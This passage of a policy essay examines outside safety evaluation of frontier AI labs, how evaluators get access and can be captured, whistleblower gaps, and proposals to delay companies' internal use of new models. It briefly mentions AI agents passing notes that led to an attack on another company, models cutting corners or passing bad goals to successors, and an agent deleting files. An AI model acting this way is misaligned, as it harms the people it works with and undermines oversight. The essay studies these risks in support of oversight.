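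OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is fair for a pilot the company started voluntarily, but the pilot is not what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Even limited access can produce important findings. NPR reports that METR's heavily redacted autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research raised concern in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

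### Secrecy, security and capture

Companies have reason to limit what outsiders see, because evaluators who study training at several companies will learn trade secrets from each. Apollo Research proposes that evaluators review the sensitive material in private and publish only their conclusions. This protects the secrets, but readers can't see the evidence and have to trust the evaluators.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because they need to keep some test questions private. If a company sees the questions, it can train a model to answer them, which makes the test worthless. Keeping questions private is harder when evaluators work on the company's own machines, as Transluce's staff will.

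Those machines do help with security, because an embedded evaluator is one more insider who could steal or leak something. GovAI argues that embedded assessments can give deeper access under stronger controls. A company can also vet the people it lets in. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for screening, but a company could also use this power to keep out its sharpest critics.

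Capture, in which evaluators come to favour the company they are supposed to check, is harder to guard against and can happen even when evaluators are honest. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' good side because access is voluntary. METR refuses payment, but its account of its own choices suggests that this pressure affects it too.

Money can add to the pressure. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Even if Goodfire is candid with OpenAI, it is a poor choice as the public's only outside check on a company that has tried to buy it.

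A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than a company's good intentions, because the company could not stop working with them after a bad report. The outside auditors promised under the voluntary White House Accord will not have this protection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Von Arx told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI made such conversations look risky.

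The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in which they denied mishandling sensitive information.

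Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

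OpenAI disputed this on 9 October. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company was not more specific.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to METR can still tell METR something the company has not cleared. Without seeing the messages or the policy, an outsider can't judge whether anyone broke a rule or whether the dismissal was fair.

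Whoever was right, a cautious employee would now tell an evaluator less. Employees know that a colleague who dealt with METR lost his job, and they cannot tell from the public explanation where the limit was. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already made former colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, though there is no public evidence of how many people have changed their behaviour.

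OpenAI's terms for Apollo, published in November, limit how Apollo can gather and publish information from employees. Employees on an approved list can talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

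The list protects the employees on it, who know the company allows them to talk. But it doesn't protect an employee who wants to warn an evaluator privately about a manager, and who may have the most important information.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate the problem. It does not cover the same report made to a private organisation such as METR, even if the company invited that organisation in, so a safety researcher who could report a danger to the attorney general with legal protection may have none under this law when telling METR.

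The danger also has to be very serious for the law to protect someone who reports it. In May, an OpenAI employee who saw agents leaving one another notes in a software store could hardly have known that this would lead to an attack on another company. Evaluators would most like to hear about early signs like these, but the law is least likely to protect people who report them.

In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They too mainly protect reports made inside the company or to public authorities.

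Companies could fill much of this gap in their agreements with evaluators. They could promise not to punish employees for answering an evaluator's questions honestly, and let employees speak to the evaluator in confidence about safety. The evaluator would still have to keep trade secrets confidential. If a company believed an employee had revealed too much, someone outside management could review the case before the company fired them. OpenAI already lets Transluce take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and could give its own staff the same right.

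## Should companies wait before using a new model themselves?

If staff are already using a model, even an evaluator with good access comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. In late 2026, several people proposed requiring companies to wait before using their own new models. They disagree about which uses to delay, for how long, and whether the public should get the model first.

### What each proposal would delay

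Anthropic has adopted a short wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to a company commitment quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors.

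Staff can still use the model for other work during those 14 days, so an agent could delete a colleague's files on the first day. It is also somewhat unclear when the 14 days begin. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks while its training continued, and a wait that starts "after training" may not cover such unfinished versions.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) avoids both problems by giving each checkpoint its own waiting period, during which only safety testing is allowed. Wang describes this as one form of an idea from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has discussed allowing only models at least nine months old to do AI research.

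Brinton and Patel would make public release the condition for using a model in research.

| Proposal | What staff may not do with a new model | When they may start |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Research to make future models more capable | 14 days after training |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same | After 60 to 90 days at first, though an agency could lengthen this |
| Wang | Anything except safety testing | 10 days after filing at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
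| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | 9 months after training |
| Brinton | AI research and development | Once the model is public |
| Patel | Help build its successor | After 90 days of public use |

### A training run under Wang's rule

Under Wang's rule, the company sends an auditor a hash for each checkpoint, a short string of characters calculated from the checkpoint's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the auditor can later confirm, without holding a copy of the weights, that a checkpoint is the one the company filed.

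Suppose the wait is 30 days and a company is training a model called Heron, which is clearly more capable than anything its staff have used. The company saves three checkpoints and files each one the same day. It then finds a fault in the final checkpoint and trains a corrected version.

| Checkpoint | Filed | Staff can use it from |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 March | 31 March |
| Middle | 15 March | 14 April |
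| Final | 1 April | 1 May |
| Corrected | 10 April | 10 May |

Training continues during the delay, because Wang does not count further training of a checkpoint as internal use. Wang considered blocking further training too, but thought companies would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Research ideas would also pile up during the delay, which might make the next model's improvement more sudden.

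After 31 March, staff always have some version of Heron, but it is at least a month old, so the wait works more like a permanent lag than a pause.

The rule handles corrected checkpoints awkwardly. From 1 to 9 May, staff may use the faulty checkpoint but not the corrected one, because the correction changed the hash and started a new wait. The emergency exception would not normally help, since it allows early use of one named checkpoint only to respond to a specific incident. Wang mentions a variation in which the wait starts with any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one staff will use. That would solve the problem, but someone would have to judge what counts as similar.

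#### How a company could get round it

The company could claim that Heron is too small an improvement for the rule to cover. Wang's rule covers a whole model family as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company therefore can't avoid the rule through a series of small improvements, because each checkpoint is compared with that same older model. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, though Wang has not decided what it should be.

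"Substantially" would still be hard to define. A company could exempt a model like Anthropic's Model 2 by pointing to its small gain on a general index. But that model's larger advantage was in solving Anthropic's own research problems, which is the kind of work the wait is meant to slow.

A company could also get around the rule by delaying its tests. The waiting period starts when the company files the hash, so it could automatically file the hash of a new checkpoint every night and leave the testing until the last week of the wait. To prevent this, the auditor would need to see when the tests ran as well as when the hash arrived.

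The company could also disguise ordinary work as something the rule allows. It could give Heron real research problems as safety tests or training environments and keep the solutions. This would be hard to police because realistic tasks make good tests. OpenAI, for example, already replays records of its employees' work to check how new models behave.

### Would a wait help testers find faults?

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, its first review of a model before wide internal use, lasted 24 hours. Even 14 days would give testers far more time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 sessions and testers run 5,000 sessions a day. If the tests resemble the work staff will give the model, testers have about a 5% chance of seeing the misbehaviour within one day, 50% within 14 days and 95% within 60 days.

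Fourteen days is still short by the standards of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about twice as long. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them testing it.

A fixed wait should also take some pressure off evaluators. If nobody may use the model until 1 May, the company gains nothing by rushing the tests in April. The pressure would return at the end of April if the evaluators wanted more time, because all of these waits end on schedule whatever the tests have found. Staff could then start using the model unless another rule stopped them. Amodei's legislative proposal includes such a rule, which would let the government block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

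Some faults would not show up during a short wait. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those that arise when many agents work together, when tasks are very long, or when a model remembers earlier work. If a model starts to cut corners only after keeping notes on a project for two months, a 14-day test can't reveal it. Wang therefore suggests that the wait may need to get longer over time.

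None of the proposed waits would have prevented the attacks of summer 2026, because those happened during tests. A longer testing period could even lead to more such test runs, so a company needs a good sandbox before it can benefit from waiting.

Waiting also delays what a company learns from staff use, which is how Anthropic found Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, acknowledges that internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment, but favours trying models first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. Anthropic's version of the wait allows this, since staff can give the model other work immediately. Wang's version protects the company's systems better but delays these discoveries.

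Wang's rule would delay some safety research too. During the wait, researchers could test Heron but could not use it to write a better monitor or analyse another model's behaviour. Anthropic's wait allows such work, which leaves the company to decide what counts as capabilities research. A tool that finds faults in training runs, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

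### How much would a wait slow AI development?

Amodei's main reason for a wait is to stop AI research from speeding up too quickly as models take over more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If the 14-day wait continued throughout the period in which AI automates research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

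A longer wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first of those milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting model but estimate the delay to superintelligence. They find that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this small because researchers keep using the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Because both analyses use the same forecasting model, their broad agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

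Häggström calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its models, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the company gains 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, and thinks six generations may be an overestimate.

These gains are small by Amodei's own standard. Gould and Bostock quote his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In their estimates, neither the 14-day wait nor the 60-day one comes close to that. Lifland still welcomes Anthropic's experiment, partly because it gives the company practice at waiting.

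A government could also limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such a cap about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

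Amodei also announced in the same essay that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Unlike OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, the delay was not a response to an incident.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make its models more capable. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) says the delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

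Lifland estimates that this delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate does not apply to the 14-day wait, which delays the use of a finished model rather than the start of a new one. It also leaves out the security benefit that Anthropic mainly wanted. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

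### Would rivals wait too?

A company that waits alone risks falling behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company could probably wait 14 days without losing much ground. Waiting 90 days for each new model would be much harder to sustain alone, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law to require it.

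Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defends Amodei with an illustration in which the future has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. In that case, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The argument depends on those two numbers, and every company has a reason to believe it is more careful than its rivals.

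An American law requiring companies to wait would remove much of the disadvantage against domestic competitors but would not bind Chinese companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

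### Should the public get the model first?

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a model's release while staff use it. Staff may use the model to build a better successor, and if the model has bad goals, it may pass them on. Testing the successor before its release could then be too late. Meanwhile, the public knows less about what AI can do, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

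According to the post, early release also has costs. It probably increases misuse in the short term. It also lets rivals use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which the post describes as perhaps the biggest drawback.

This warning does not apply to Anthropic's wait or Wang's, because both delay internal use without changing the release date. They could narrow the gap between staff and the public. The gap would widen if a company or regulator delayed public release by more than it delayed internal use.

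Brinton's rule would narrow the gap further, and Brinton argues it would do so without badly hurting companies' revenue or giving up the American lead over China. But it has no fixed waiting period, so a company could release a model in the morning and use it for research that afternoon. Brinton accepts that the rule alone would not slow development enough.

Patel's rule would add a real delay, because a model would need 90 days of public use before the company could use it for AI research. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to give customers a model, it should not trust the model to build its successor, which is far more dangerous work. The public version could have extra filters, so Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research once Fable had been public for 90 days.

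Patel also claims that before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve every problem it would have to solve before releasing the model publicly. This claim is too strong, because a model could be too risky to give to millions of strangers and still be fairly safe in a well-guarded research project.

Ninety days of public use without incident would also be limited evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the rule but doubts that public use would show this. Those doubts seem justified, because customers don't give a model access to an AI company's code or an engineer's permissions. Patel even suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. Public use would then never test the model on the work that the waiting period is supposed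 to clear it for.

The better argument for the rule concerns companies' incentives. Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model requires filters, legal work and extra training that don't speed up AI research. In a passage AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites an estimate from a leaked investor letter that Anthropic's own use accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. If that share keeps rising, Anthropic will have less reason to put effort into public releases. Under Patel's rule or Brinton's, Anthropic would have had to release some version of Model 2 before using it to help build later models.
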